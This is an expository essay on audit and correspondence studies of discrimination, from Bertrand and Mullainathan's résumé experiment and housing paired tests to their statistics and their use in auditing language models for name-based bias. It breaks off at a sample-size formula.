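# Audit and correspondence studies as tools for measuring the effects of AI on society

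## How paired tests and correspondence studies work

An audit study is a field experiment that measures whether people or organisations treat requests differently when only one feature changes, such as the race that a name suggests. Researchers send matched testers or written requests to recipients who do not know they are being studied, then compare the responses. An audit study done entirely in writing, for example with fictitious job applications or emails, is called a correspondence study. Economists, sociologists and political scientists have used audit studies mostly to measure discrimination in hiring and housing. *Audit Studies* (Gaddis, 2018) lists many other features that researchers have varied, including criminal records, disability, military service, religion and unemployment spells. Since about 2010, researchers have applied the same approach to software, and more recently to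 AI models.

### One study from start to finish

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) tested whether American employers treat Black and white applicants with the same qualifications differently. They sent applications from fictitious applicants to employers who advertised jobs in sales, clerical work, administrative support and customer service in the Sunday editions of the Boston Globe and the Chicago Tribune between July 2001 and May 2002. They skipped ads that told applicants to phone or turn up in person, since a fictitious applicant can do neither.

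They then created realistic applications for fictitious people. They took résumés that job seekers had posted on two websites more than six months earlier and removed the names and contact details. They adapted each résumé for the other city, giving a Boston résumé, for example, a Chicago school and a Chicago employer in the same industry. They sorted the results into a stronger and a weaker pool, then widened the gap in quality by adding a few items to the stronger résumés, such as volunteer work, a certificate or a foreign language.

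The identity signal, the detail that shows the recipient which group the sender belongs to, was the applicant's name. The researchers used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to pick first names that were far more common in one group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, to guess the race of someone with that name, and dropped the names that many people did not associate with the expected race. These included Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black names in the birth records.

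For each ad, the team chose four suitable résumés, two from the stronger pool and two from the weaker one. It randomly gave one résumé in each pair a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. It also randomized the postal address, font, layout and cover letter style. The same résumé therefore went out sometimes as Emily's and sometimes as Lakisha's, so its quality could not favour either group over the whole experiment.

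The researchers faxed most of the applications. They gave each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality its own phone number with a voice mailbox. When an employer left a message, they used the names in it to find the matching résumé and ad. Invitations sent by post would not have reached them, because the addresses were invented, but several personnel managers told them that employers hardly ever invite applicants that way.

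Of the 2,435 résumés with white-sounding names, 9.65 percent received a callback, compared with 6.45 percent of the 2,435 with Black-sounding names. The response gap, the difference between the two rates, is 3.20 percentage points. An applicant with a white-sounding name had to answer about 10 ads to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black-sounding name about 15. The white rate is 50 percent higher than the Black rate, or equivalently, the Black rate is a third lower than the white rate. Writers often confuse these two comparisons, a mistake that reporting the gap in percentage points avoids. For example, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) write in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that Black applicants were about 50 percent less likely to hear back.

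Bertrand and Mullainathan also expressed the gap in years of work experience. Each extra year raised the chance of a callback by about 0.4 percentage points, so a white-sounding name raised callbacks as much as roughly eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50 to 10.79 percent with a white-sounding name, but only from 6.19 to 6.70 percent with a Black-sounding one.

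Counting by ad gives a different view of the same data. The team answered 1,323 ads, and 1,103 of those employers called nobody. Another 63 called equal numbers from each group. Of the rest, 111 favoured the white-sounding names and 46 favoured the Black-sounding ones. Only these 157 cases show the direction of unequal treatment. In a design with two requests per recipient, the equivalent is the discordant pair, a matched pair in which one member got a favourable response and the other did not. Some of the 46 employers may have preferred Black applicants, but some probably picked up one fax and mislaid another, and the same is true of an unknown share of the 111. Four résumés per employer are enough to describe the average employer but far too few to judge any particular one, so Kline, Rose and Walters later sent repeated applications to each of 108 large employers.

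The measure is also limited because a name can suggest social class as well as race, and a callback doesn't always lead to a job offer.

### From activist tests to written applications

Activists used the method before it became a routine academic tool. According to both Gaddis and Vecchione et al., it began in the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups worked with researchers to document discrimination. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) dates the first housing tests to the 1950s and describes one in which a New York civil rights committee sent a Black tester to a rental firm and, after that tester had left, a white tester with the same list of requirements. The committee tested 27 firms in November 1953 and March 1954 and found discrimination at 22.

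Groups like this one had few laws to invoke, so they used their results to persuade. That changed in New York City in 1958, when a ban on discrimination in private housing took effect. In August 1960, a Black family was told that a Brooklyn apartment was no longer available, and the local branch of the Congress of Racial Equality, a civil rights organisation, had testers phone to ask about it. Over the next five days, white callers were told that the apartment was available, while callers who said they were Black were told that it was taken. Evidence of this kind went to the city's enforcement agency and later to the federal courts. In 1982, the US Supreme Court upheld the use of testers in fair housing cases.

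In Britain, a government board commissioned the researcher W. W. Daniel to study racial discrimination. His team doubted that interviews alone would give a true picture or convince anyone with firm views, so they sent out testers in threes, usually a white English applicant, a white immigrant and a Black applicant, to ask for jobs, housing and services. Gaddis credits the report with helping to extend the Race Relations Act to employment and housing in 1968. A year later, Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke ran the first known correspondence study, sending 256 applications by post in response to 128 British advertisements for white-collar jobs.

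The largest paired tests are the four national studies that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development has sponsored since 1977. The table uses figures that Oh and Yinger compiled. It shows the size of each study and how often, in rental tests with Black and white partners, the agent told only the white tester that the advertised home was available.

| Year | Tests in the whole study | Metropolitan areas | Only the white tester heard that the home was available | Net measure |
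|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 3,264 | 40 | 30% | 19 points |
| 1989 | 3,800 | 25 | 19% | 7 points |
| 2000 | 4,600 | 23 | 12% | 4 points |
| 2012 | 8,047 | 28 | 5% | 0 points |

The net measure subtracts the tests in which only the Black tester got the favorable answer. The subtraction matters because circumstances can change between the two visits, for example if somebody rents the apartment. The order of the visits can therefore distort a result. In the 1977 rental tests the Black tester always went first, whereas the later studies randomized the order. Testers in 1977 also asked about a type of home rather than a specific advertised one, so the long decline in the table is approximate. The decline also did not extend to everything agents do. In the 2012 sales tests, agents showed the white buyer more homes than the Black buyer in 37 percent of cases, and the net difference was still 9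 points.

Researchers next used paired tests to study hiring. In 1989 the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, sent pairs of Hispanic and white testers to apply for almost 300 entry-level jobs in Chicago and San Diego. In 1990 it ran nearly 450 audits with pairs of Black and white testers in Chicago and Washington. In both studies, employers gave the white testers more interviews and job offers than their partners.

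Live testers can pursue a request much further than researchers can by letter, all the way to an offer or a viewing. Bertrand and Mullainathan cited several problems with live testers as their reasons for using written applications instead. Researchers can match two people for height, age, accent and clothes and coach them for days, and an employer may still see differences that the researchers missed. The testers know what the study is about and do not actually want the job, so their expectations can influence the interview. Hiring and training them costs so much that a study can afford only a few pairs, so one badly matched pair can determine the result. Oh and Yinger make the more basic point that researchers cannot randomly assign race to testers, although they can easily do so with written applications.

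Most of the field has since moved to written tests, partly because online applications and email have spread. These tests cover only what Vecchione and colleagues call a "thin slice" of the process, since a correspondence study can detect unequal treatment only at the stage when someone receives a stranger's message.

### Letters to legislators

Correspondence studies can also measure outcomes other than getting a job or a home. Butler and Broockman (2011), in *Do Politicians Racially Discriminate Against Constituents?*, measured only whether an official answers, and their experiment is a good model of a responsiveness study. In October 2008, a month before a presidential election, they emailed 4,859 state legislators in 44 US states. Each legislator received one short message from a voter, named either Jake Mueller or DeShawn Jackson, who asked how to register. The voter also asked about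 taking part in future primary elections, and the wording specified Democratic primaries, Republican primaries or no party. The two names and three wordings made six versions of the email.

The party wording tested another explanation for the gap. Black Americans vote overwhelmingly for Democrats, so a Republican office might neglect DeShawn because it assumes he does too. If that fully explained the gap, the gap should disappear when the email states the sender's party.

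The researchers assigned the versions by block randomisation. They grouped the legislators by state, chamber, party and whether they were up for re-election, then randomly assigned the versions within each group. The six sets of recipients were therefore alike on those four characteristics and differed on others only by chance. The researchers counted any reply by election day, 4 November, as a response.

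Of the offices emailed, 2,747 (56.5 percent) replied. The headline result comes from the third of emails that mentioned no party, where 60.5 percent of offices answered Jake and 55.3 percent answered DeShawn. The gap is 5.1 points before rounding, and if names made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about four times in a hundred. Emails that mentioned a party showed no overall gap. Across all six versions, about 57.4 percent of offices answered Jake and 55.6 percent answered DeShawn, a difference that chance could easily produce.

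The evidence of discrimination is stronger when the results are split by the legislators' own race than when they are pooled. When the email mentioned no party, white Democrats answered DeShawn 6.8 points less often than Jake, and white Republicans 7.6 points less often. Legislators from minority groups tended to favour DeShawn, and the Democrats among them answered him 16.5 points more often. That figure comes from only 183 emails. Butler and Broockman also caution that something else about these legislators may explain the contrast, because the study could randomise the sender's name but not the legislator's race.

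Bertrand and Mullainathan sent four messages to each recipient. Sending only one lowers the risk of detection (a recipient suspecting a test), because nobody sees two suspiciously similar requests. But the researcher can no longer compare two responses from the same office and needs a larger sample for the same precision.

### What the comparison estimates

A little notation makes clear what these studies measure. Take one recipient. Let Y(1) be that recipient's response if the request carries one version of the signal, say DeShawn's name, and Y(0) the response if it carries the other. Each is 1 for a reply and 0 for silence. The effect of the name on this recipient is Y(1) − Y(0), and a study with N recipients aims at the average:

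$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\right]$$

Researchers cannot measure the effect of a name on a single recipient. A legislator who received DeShawn's email did not receive the same email from Jake at the same moment, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. For this reason, and to protect reputations, Butler and Broockman refused to report how any individual office behaved. Sending each recipient several requests does not recover the missing outcome either, because, as in the Boston and Chicago study, an employer sees both kinds of name but on different résumés.

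Random assignment solves the problem for the average. Let D be 1 if the lot gives a recipient DeShawn's email and 0 if it gives Jake's. The lot is blind to how anybody would respond, so the legislators who got DeShawn's email are a fair sample of all the legislators, and their reply rate estimates the average of Y(1). The reply rate to Jake estimates the average of Y(0) in the same way. Hence, in expectation,

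$$E[Y \mid D=1]-E[Y \mid D=0]=E[Y(1)]-E[Y(0)]=\tau$$

provided that no recipient's answer depends on which version somebody else received.

Ordinary records lack this property. Suppose a researcher had collected real mail to the legislators and compared reply rates for Black and white constituents. Districts with many minority residents more often elect minority legislators, and in this experiment minority Democrats answered far less mail than white Democrats, regardless of the name on it. Black constituents would therefore have had a lower reply rate even if every office had ignored names. In the notation, the recipients with D = 1 would have differed from those with D = 0 in their Y(0), and the comparison would have mixed that difference with the effect of the name. Statistical controls can adjust only for recorded differences. Bertrand and Mullainathan make the same complaint about labour-force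 surveys, which leave out much of what an employer sees when choosing whom to hire.

Asking the recipients is no better. People who discriminate may fear a lawsuit, may want to look fair, or may not know that they do it. Gaddis knows of no project since the late 1980s in which employers were clearly candid about racial discrimination. Surveys also record what people believe and remember, while the researcher wants to know what they do. Even a perfectly honest employer could not observe the effect of the name, Y(1) − Y(0), because an employer who read Lakisha's résumé never saw what he would have done with the same résumé from Emily.

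An average response gap near zero can mean that nobody reacts to the signal, or that opposite reactions cancel out. When the email mentioned no party, Democratic legislators as a whole answered DeShawn only 2.7 percentage points less often than Jake, a gap well within chance, because white and minority legislators favored different names.

### Where AI can sit in the exchange

Butler and Broockman wrote to official addresses and did not know whether the politician or a member of staff had replied, so the gap they measured belongs to the office and not necessarily to the politician. This uncertainty is greater when software takes part. Head and Metaxa, in *AI Auditing*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania, trace the history of audits from housing and job tests to algorithms and language models. One of their early examples is Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that Google's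 advertisements were 25 percent more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. Vecchione and colleagues warn against examining a model apart from the people who use it, because a hiring manager who receives a "fair" shortlist can bring the bias back at the next step.

The meaning of a response gap therefore depends on which of four roles the AI plays. If it evaluates the request, as when a language model ranks résumés, a gap means that its evaluation changes with the identity signal. If it answers users, as a chatbot does, a gap means that people who present themselves differently get different information or service. If it writes the request and a person reads it, a gap between responses to AI-written and human-written messages measures how the writing affects people, and is not evidence of bias in the model. If it works unseen inside the organisation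 that replies, sorting mail or drafting answers, a gap reflects the combined effect of staff and software, and an outsider cannot tell from the replies alone how much each contributed.

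## When the signal or the outcome misleads

Random assignment guarantees that a response gap comes from the signal the researchers varied, but recipients may miss that signal or interpret it differently than the researchers intended. Callbacks also may not accurately reflect the treatment people finally get. These problems recur when the recipient is a language model, sometimes in a different form, but they are often easier to fix.

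### What else a name suggests

A name is a convenient identity signal because it fits into any application, but it suggests more than race. An employer who reads "Lakisha" may imagine a poorer family or a younger woman, and one who reads a foreign name may wonder about the applicant's English. Comparing two names isolates race only if both lead the recipient to the same beliefs about everything else, and few pairs come close to meeting this condition, which methodologists call information equivalence.

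How much this matters depends on whether employers draw the extra belief from the applicant's race or from the name itself. Some employers infer from an applicant's race that she is probably poorer or less well schooled. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and use taste discrimination for an employer's preference not to hire members of a group. US rules forbid employers to make such assumptions, as Neumark (2012) points out in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, so a gap that arises this way is still discrimination in the legal sense. But a name can also signal class directly. If poorer Black parents choose a certain name more often than richer ones do, an employer may mark down an applicant with that name for class and treat a Black applicant with another name better. The study then overstates the effect of race, and the response gap alone can't separate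 that effect from the effect of the class signalled by the name.

Researchers can reduce the problem by having people rate names for class, age and foreignness as well as race, and choosing pairs that differ only in race. Using many names also helps, because researchers can recompute the results without each name in turn to see whether a finding depends on one odd name. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) did this in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, an audit of five language models using 40 names from a database that Elizabeth Elder and Matthew Hayes had validated. They concede that their design cannot separate race from the social standing the names suggest.

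Language models pick up the same mixture of signals from names. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a set of test cases in hiring, lending and medical triage, includes a check of what its names convey. The check recovered the intended race almost perfectly, but perceived social status closely followed race. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026), six locally run models completed sentences by choosing one of two first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models preferred names that were less stereotypically male, older, more popular and whiter, in descending order of effect. An auditor who pairs a common white name with a rare Black one could therefore mistake a preference for familiar names for a racial one.

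However, choosing a name to fill a blank is very different from rejecting a candidate. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) gives the example of a model that links a surname to an elite university. The link alone is no evidence that the model will favour people with that surname in a later decision.

Auditors can ask a model what it took the signal to mean, but asking an employer would reveal the test. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues altered real applications for teaching jobs in Texas to suggest different races and genders. They changed names, titles and pronouns, removed mentions of a husband or wife, and replaced the applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities chosen at random. They then asked the models for each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers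 matched the intended ones more than 90 percent of the time. Because the check covered only race and gender, it could confirm that the models detected the signal but not that they detected nothing else.

A more demanding check is to signal the same group in several ways. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race through a first name, African American English, earlier conversations, or an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male". For each request they measured how much adding the signal changed the model's answer, and then correlated these changes across requests.

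Names from three different lists shifted the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. The shifts from names and explicit statements correlated at about 0.84, but those from dialect correlated with the other signals at only about 0.49. With the type of signal held fixed, the shifts for Black and white users correlated at about 0.98. How the researchers signalled race thus affected the answers more than which race they signalled. Part of the 0.98 correlation may arise because every name reached the model inside the same kind of memory note, which may shift an answer whichever name it contains.

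The conclusions about bias also depended on the signal. Names produced little or no average difference between Black and white users, while dialect and explicit statements of race often produced one. GPT-5.2's legal advice favoured Black users with some signals and white users with others. A name audit that finds no gap is therefore weak evidence about how a model treats people who reveal their race by the way they write.

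### Recipients who never see the signal

Researchers often try to rule out a competing explanation by telling recipients something they might otherwise guess. Butler and Broockman did so when they named a party's primary in some of their emails to legislators. Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos (2024), in *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry in Exposure*, criticize this design because the sender's name appears in the inbox, but the party appears only in the body of the email. An office that deletes an email from DeShawn unopened never sees the stated party, and may have deleted the email because of the party it guessed from his name.

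Their argument sorts offices by which emails each would open. The figures below are invented to show the consequences.

| Offices that would open | Share of all offices | Reply rate, white sender | Reply rate, Black sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either email | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Only the white sender's | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Neither email | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| All offices | 100% | 50% | 48% |

Only offices that would open either email can see the party whichever sender they get, so only their behaviour reveals whether race matters once party is known. In this example it makes no difference to them. The study nevertheless finds a gap of 2 points, and the researchers would read it as discrimination that party cannot explain, although the offices that caused it never learned the Black sender's party. The general formula for the error is

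$$E[\hat\tau]-\tau_{AO}=(\pi_{AO}-1)\,\tau_{AO}+\pi_{OW}\,\tau_{OW}+\pi_{OB}\,\tau_{OB}$$

Here π is a group's share of all offices and τ is the effect of the Black sender's name within that group. The subscripts stand for offices that always open the email (AO), open only the white sender's (OW) or open only the Black sender's (OB). The example gives (0.6 − 1) × 0 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02, the 2-point gap. That gap is still a correct estimate of how the name affects a sender's chance of a reply, but using it to rule out party as the reason is a mistake.

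Analysing only the emails that offices opened makes the problem worse. Offices open 70 percent of the white sender's emails and answer 50 of every 70, or 71 percent. They open 60 percent of the Black sender's and answer 48 of every 60, or 80 percent. Among opened emails, the Black sender therefore appears to have a 9-point advantage. Offices see the name before deciding whether to open an email, so dropping unopened emails removes reluctant offices from the Black sender's group but leaves similar offices in the white sender's. Methodologists call this post-treatment bias. It also distorts comparisons of how long or friendly replies are when researchers look only at the offices that replied. Researchers can avoid it by defining an outcome for every recipient, such as whether the office sent a friendly reply, and counting silence as a no.

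Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos offer two designs that reveal the sender's race and party at the same time. Researchers can put the party in the subject line, for instance by asking how to vote in that party's primary, so that every office can see the name and party before deciding whether to open the email. Where that would look unnatural, they can use the same sender name and subject line for every email and reveal both race and party in the body. Opening then cannot depend on race, so the gap among all offices equals the gap among openers multiplied by the share who open. For example, if a study finds a gap of 5 points and 55 percent of offices reply, at least 55 percent must have opened the email, so the gap among openers is between 5 and about 9 points.

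Tracking software can narrow that range, but it makes errors too. It places an invisible image in the email and records when somebody downloads it. Some security programs download the image automatically, usually in the same minute the email arrives, and others block it. If somebody replies to an email that the software lists as unopened, the image must have been blocked.

A language model can return an answer that researchers cannot use. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told fourteen models to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to advance a candidate, and excluded every answer that contained neither word. Even a few such exclusions can matter. For one model, Grok-4.1-fast, they report a gap of 0.40 percentage points in favour of Black-sounding names, a net difference of 96 pairs out of 24,024. If a model declined to assess about a hundred Black-named files but advanced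 their white-named twins, dropping those pairs would create a gap of that size where none existed. Asking for a single word probably keeps such cases rare, but only a count of exclusions for each group would show whether they affected the result.

Refusals can depend on the group involved. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports some of the lowest refusal rates for Americans, Canadians and the French. Among religions, it reports the highest rates for Jews and Muslims in every model tested. An auditor can treat a refusal as an outcome in its own right, since an applicant does not advance if the model will not assess their file.

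Measuring refusals requires a reliable way to recognise them, and evasive answers make this difficult. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) had reviewers check a keyword rule by hand on equal numbers of answers classed as refusals and answers not classed as refusals, because a simple random sample would have contained too few refusals to test the rule. The reviewers found no compliant answers misclassed as refusals, and they counted conversational evasions as "soft refusals".

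Asking again until the model answers also distorts the results, because it erases refusals that occur only some of the time. Morla and colleagues kept the usable answer whenever a second attempt succeeded, but this affected only three answers, all from one model.

Taking a subset of the data can unbalance the groups being compared, even if no answer is missing. Vohra and Ravikiran reran part of their hiring test with reworded instructions. In that part, the Black names happened to be on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording against 3.39 for the others. The raw difference of −0.32 for Black names made it look as if the new wording had reversed the models' preferences, but the difference shrank to −0.01 once the comparison used the same applications for both groups.

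An auditor can also vary a detail that never reaches the model. If an employer strips names from files before a model reads them, a test that changes only names will find no gap. Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from their applications and found that models could still infer race and gender accurately from the rest. A null result on names would not show whether or how the model uses those inferences.

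### Equal averages, unequal spreads

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised an objection that applies even when names signal group membership perfectly and every employer sees them. An employer may see identical qualifications and believe that the two groups are equally good on average in everything the résumé leaves out, yet a response gap can still appear, and it can favor either group.

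The cause is the yes-or-no decision. An employer accepts an applicant if the quality visible on paper, x, plus an unobserved part exceeds some bar, c. The unobserved part follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a spread (standard deviation) of σ. The chance of acceptance is then

$$\Pr(\text{accept})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-c}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The table compares a group with a spread of 1 and a group with a spread of 2.

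| Visible quality | Accepted, spread of 1 | Accepted, spread of 2 | Gap in favour of the wider group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units below the bar | 2% | 16% | +14 points |
| 1 unit below | 16% | 31% | +15 points |
| At the bar | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 unit above | 84% | 69% | −15 points |
| 2 units above | 98% | 84% | −14 points |

An audit can find discrimination where the employer holds everyone to the same standard, if two groups are equal on average in the qualities a résumé doesn't show but one group varies more. An applicant with a weak résumé meets the standard only if those qualities are unusually good, which is more common in the more varied group. An applicant with a strong résumé falls short only if they are unusually bad, which is also more common in that group. A researcher who sent weak résumés would therefore report discrimination against the less varied group, while one who sent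 strong résumés would report it against the more varied group.

It is disputed whether such a gap counts as discrimination. The applicants are treated differently because of their group. But Neumark argues that, as far as he knows, the legal literature does not regard beliefs about how much a group's members vary as discriminatory. He also argues that the gap is largely a product of the study, because real applicants have a wide range of qualifications, while the researchers sent résumés from a narrow range and so fixed where the applicants fell relative to the hiring standard. His second argument is stronger. The gap is real for applicants at that level, but it cannot be generalized to applicants at other levels.

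Neumark's correction relies on the fact that acceptance responds less to quality when the spread is wider. In the table, moving from one unit below the bar to one unit above raises acceptance by 68 percentage points in the narrow group and 38 in the wide one. Researchers who send both weak and strong résumés can measure this difference, work out the ratio of the spreads and remove the effect of the unequal spreads.

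Suppose the employer also marks the wider group down by half a unit. It then accepts 23 percent of that group's weak résumés and 60 percent of its strong ones. The employer accepts only 16 percent of the other group's weak résumés, so a study that used only weak résumés would show an advantage for the wider group instead of a penalty. Converting each percentage back into a position on the bell curve gives −0.75 and +0.25 for the wider group, and −1 and +1 for the other. The same improvement in quality moves the wider group by 1 and the other by 2, so the wider group's spread is twice as large. The midpoint of the wider group's positions is −0.25, and multiplying it by the spread of 2 gives −0.5, the half-unit penalty.

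With real data, researchers fit the same model using heteroskedastic probit, which lets the spread differ between groups. This method assumes that employers apply a bar, that the unobserved part follows a known shape (usually the bell curve), and that a given qualification adds equally to perceived quality in both groups. The last assumption is the most doubtful. An employer who gives Black applicants less credit for the same certificate will also respond less to their stronger résumés, and that prejudice will show up in the estimates as a wider spread. Studies that vary several qualifications offer a partial test, because a difference in spread alone should shrink the effects of all the qualifications in the same proportion. In Neumark's simulations, violating the assumption changed the size of the estimated discrimination but did not reverse its sign.

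Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment suits this method because they deliberately sent stronger and weaker résumés, and the stronger ones raised callbacks much less for Black-sounding names. The conventional estimate of the callback gap, holding other résumé details constant, is 3 percentage points. Neumark splits this gap into two opposing effects. Employers' lower valuation of Black applicants reduces their callback rate by 5 to 9 points, depending on the specification, while a wider spread in their unobserved qualifications raises it by 3 to 6. If so, the original study understated the discrimination. But these estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about 4 points, and the data are also compatible with equal spreads.

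Other hiring studies hold up less well under the correction. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, found more than 80 field experiments since 2000, but only 10 that had varied applicants' qualifications enough to apply it. The results of the four housing studies held up. In the six labour market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some of those losses may reflect how much data the method needs, since it increased the uncertainty several times over in the Boston and Chicago case. The table suggests one reason why the housing results held up better. Landlords responded favourably to between 39 and 59 percent of majority applicants, close to the level at which spread makes no difference, while several of the hiring studies had much lower rates.

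The objection can also apply to a language model that answers yes or no, since it too applies a bar. The model may have absorbed from human writing the idea that candidates from one group vary more. A simpler source of variation is random sampling, which makes a model's answers differ from one call to the next. Morla and colleagues found that one commercial model returned a different score on about two thirds of repeated identical calls. If scores for one group vary more than scores for another, a bar will turn equal averages into unequal acceptance rates, as in the table.

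With a model, though, auditors can check for this directly. They can submit the same file many times and compare how much the results vary, or attach the same names to files ranging from hopeless to excellent and plot how each group's acceptance rate changes with file quality. They should confirm that the model's ratings of the files match their own. When practitioners reviewed the 48 cases that Morla and colleagues had written as clear acceptances, clear rejections or borderline, they agreed with 40 of the labels.

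Auditors can also ask for a score. Neumark notes that the problem is simpler for continuous outcomes such as price quotes, because averages can be compared without a threshold. A scale from 1 to 5 removes most of the difficulty, provided that nobody converts the scores back into passes and failures. Gaebler and colleagues made that conversion with one model's ratings of 801 real applicants. A pass mark of 5 favoured Black and Hispanic applicants, a pass mark of 4 favoured white ones, and a pass mark of 3 produced near parity. These differences were imprecise, and the applicants may have differed in merit, so the reversal does not prove unequal spreads, but it does illustrate how much an audit's result can depend on the pass mark.

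### What a callback measures

Recruiting takes time, so a firm may not call an excellent candidate who seems certain to go elsewhere. *Incentivized Resume Rating* (Kessler, Low and Sullivan, 2019) argues that callbacks reflect both an employer's interest in a candidate and its guess about whether the candidate would accept the job. This could explain the odd finding that unemployed applicants typically get more callbacks than employed ones. Bertrand and Mullainathan tried to limit the problem by making sure that even their stronger applicants did not look overqualified.

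Kessler and colleagues asked employers who recruited at the University of Pennsylvania to rate résumés that the employers knew were hypothetical. The employers first rated their interest in each candidate, assuming the candidate would accept an offer, and then separately rated how likely the candidate was to accept. On average, they were no less interested in women or minority candidates. But they thought white women were less likely to accept than white men, and this belief could lower callbacks for women even at firms that want to hire them. The employers were recruiting elite graduates, so the findings may not extend to the clerical and sales jobs that most correspondence studies cover.

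The size of the gap also depends on what researchers count as a favourable response. In a Belgian experiment that Neumark and Rich reanalysed, the callback rate for applicants with Turkish names was 8.2 percentage points below the majority rate of 32.9 percent. When only immediate interview invitations were counted, the gap was 5.6 points, from a majority rate of 19.0 percent. The stricter measure gives a smaller gap in percentage points but a larger one relative to the majority rate, 29 percent compared with 25 percent.

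A correspondence study cannot observe discrimination after the callback, which compounds any discrimination before it. Suppose an employer calls back 10 of 100 white applicants and 6 of 100 Black applicants, then offers jobs to half of the white interviewees and a third of the Black ones. Five white applicants and two Black applicants get offers, so the white applicants' advantage grows from 67 percent at the callback to 150 percent at the offer. The later stages can also narrow the gap. If the employer held Black applicants to a higher standard when reading résumés, those who reach the interview may be stronger and do better there.

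A language model doesn't conduct interviews, but it may still imitate employers who pass over applicants who seem overqualified to avoid wasting an interview. An auditor can separately ask it Kessler and colleagues' two questions: how interested an employer would be in hiring the candidate, and how likely the candidate would be to accept. A model's selection is also even further from a job offer than an employer's callback, since a recruiter may still review the shortlist.

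Morla and colleagues collect a score along with each decision, because a model can rate one group lower without pushing anyone below the threshold for acceptance. In one version of their test, the model may also request one more piece of information, such as a reference check, before it decides. An applicant who gets the same answer only after extra scrutiny has not been treated equally, and an acceptance rate would not show the difference.

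Auditors must also ask for a decision that people actually make. For emergency medicine, Morla and colleagues had models choose whether to escalate a patient. The practitioner who reviewed those cases objected that triage assigns priorities and does not turn patients away, so a patient with a minor complaint who is not escalated has not been refused anything. The researchers accepted the criticism and advised readers to give the triage results less weight.

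## How many tests are needed

A response gap can arise by chance, so researchers must calculate in advance how many tests they need to distinguish a real gap from a chance one. The number depends on how often recipients treat two matched requests differently, and it is much larger when the aim is to judge a single employer. With a language model, the main difficulty is deciding what to count as a separate test, because thousands of answers may in effect come from one decision-maker.

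### Only discordant pairs carry information

Only discordant pairs reveal a preference, since an employer that calls both applicants or neither has favoured nobody. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant got a callback, and c the number in which only the Black-named applicant did. If names made no difference, each discordant pair would be as likely to fall one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. After b + c tosses, b would average (b + c)/2, with a variance of (b + c)/4. Squaring the distance between b and that average, then dividing by the variance, gives (b − c)²/(b + c). The psychologist Quinn McNemar published this test in 1947. Many researchers first subtract 1 from the difference, because counts move in whole steps while the curve they compare the result with is smooth:

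$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

If names made no difference, the result would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty.

In a study of fourteen language models, Gao and colleagues gave 24,024 pairs of applications to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs, advanced only the white-named applicant in 953, and advanced only the Black-named applicant in 443. The test statistic is (510 − 1)²/1,396, or about 186, far larger than chance alone would be expected to produce. The response gap is 510 out of 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The same test gives a statistic of 26 for Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, in which the employers who favoured one group split 111 to 46.

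Concordant pairs still affect the size of the gap. If Gao and colleagues had added 100,000 pairs of applicants so weak that the model rejected every one, the statistic would have stayed at 186, but the gap would have shrunk to 0.41 points. A large statistic is strong evidence that a preference exists, but it doesn't measure how many applicants are harmed by that preference.

When discordant pairs are scarce, only a very lopsided result can rule out chance. The table applies the coin-toss calculation exactly.

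| Discordant pairs | Most even split that is significant at the 5 percent level |
|---|---|
| 5 | None |
| 10 | 9 to 1 |
| 15 | 12 to 3 |
| 30 | 21 to 9 |
| 100 | 61 to 39 |
| 1,000 | 532 to 468 |

*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, increased its test for one-sided refusals from 30 pairs to 50 because, with a realistic share of discordant pairs, 30 could have caught only flagrant cases. Even with 50 pairs, 60 percent would have to be discordant to detect a 3-to-1 imbalance reliably, since that takes about 30 discordant pairs.

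### Turning a gap into a sample size

Researchers plan a study around its power, the chance that it will find a significant result if a gap of a given size really exists. Most aim for 80 percent. For pairs, they can use a formula that R. J. Connor published in 1987 and that Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a command in a statistics package, builds on:

$$n=\frac{\left[z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{d}+z_{\beta}\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\right]^2}{\delta^2}$$

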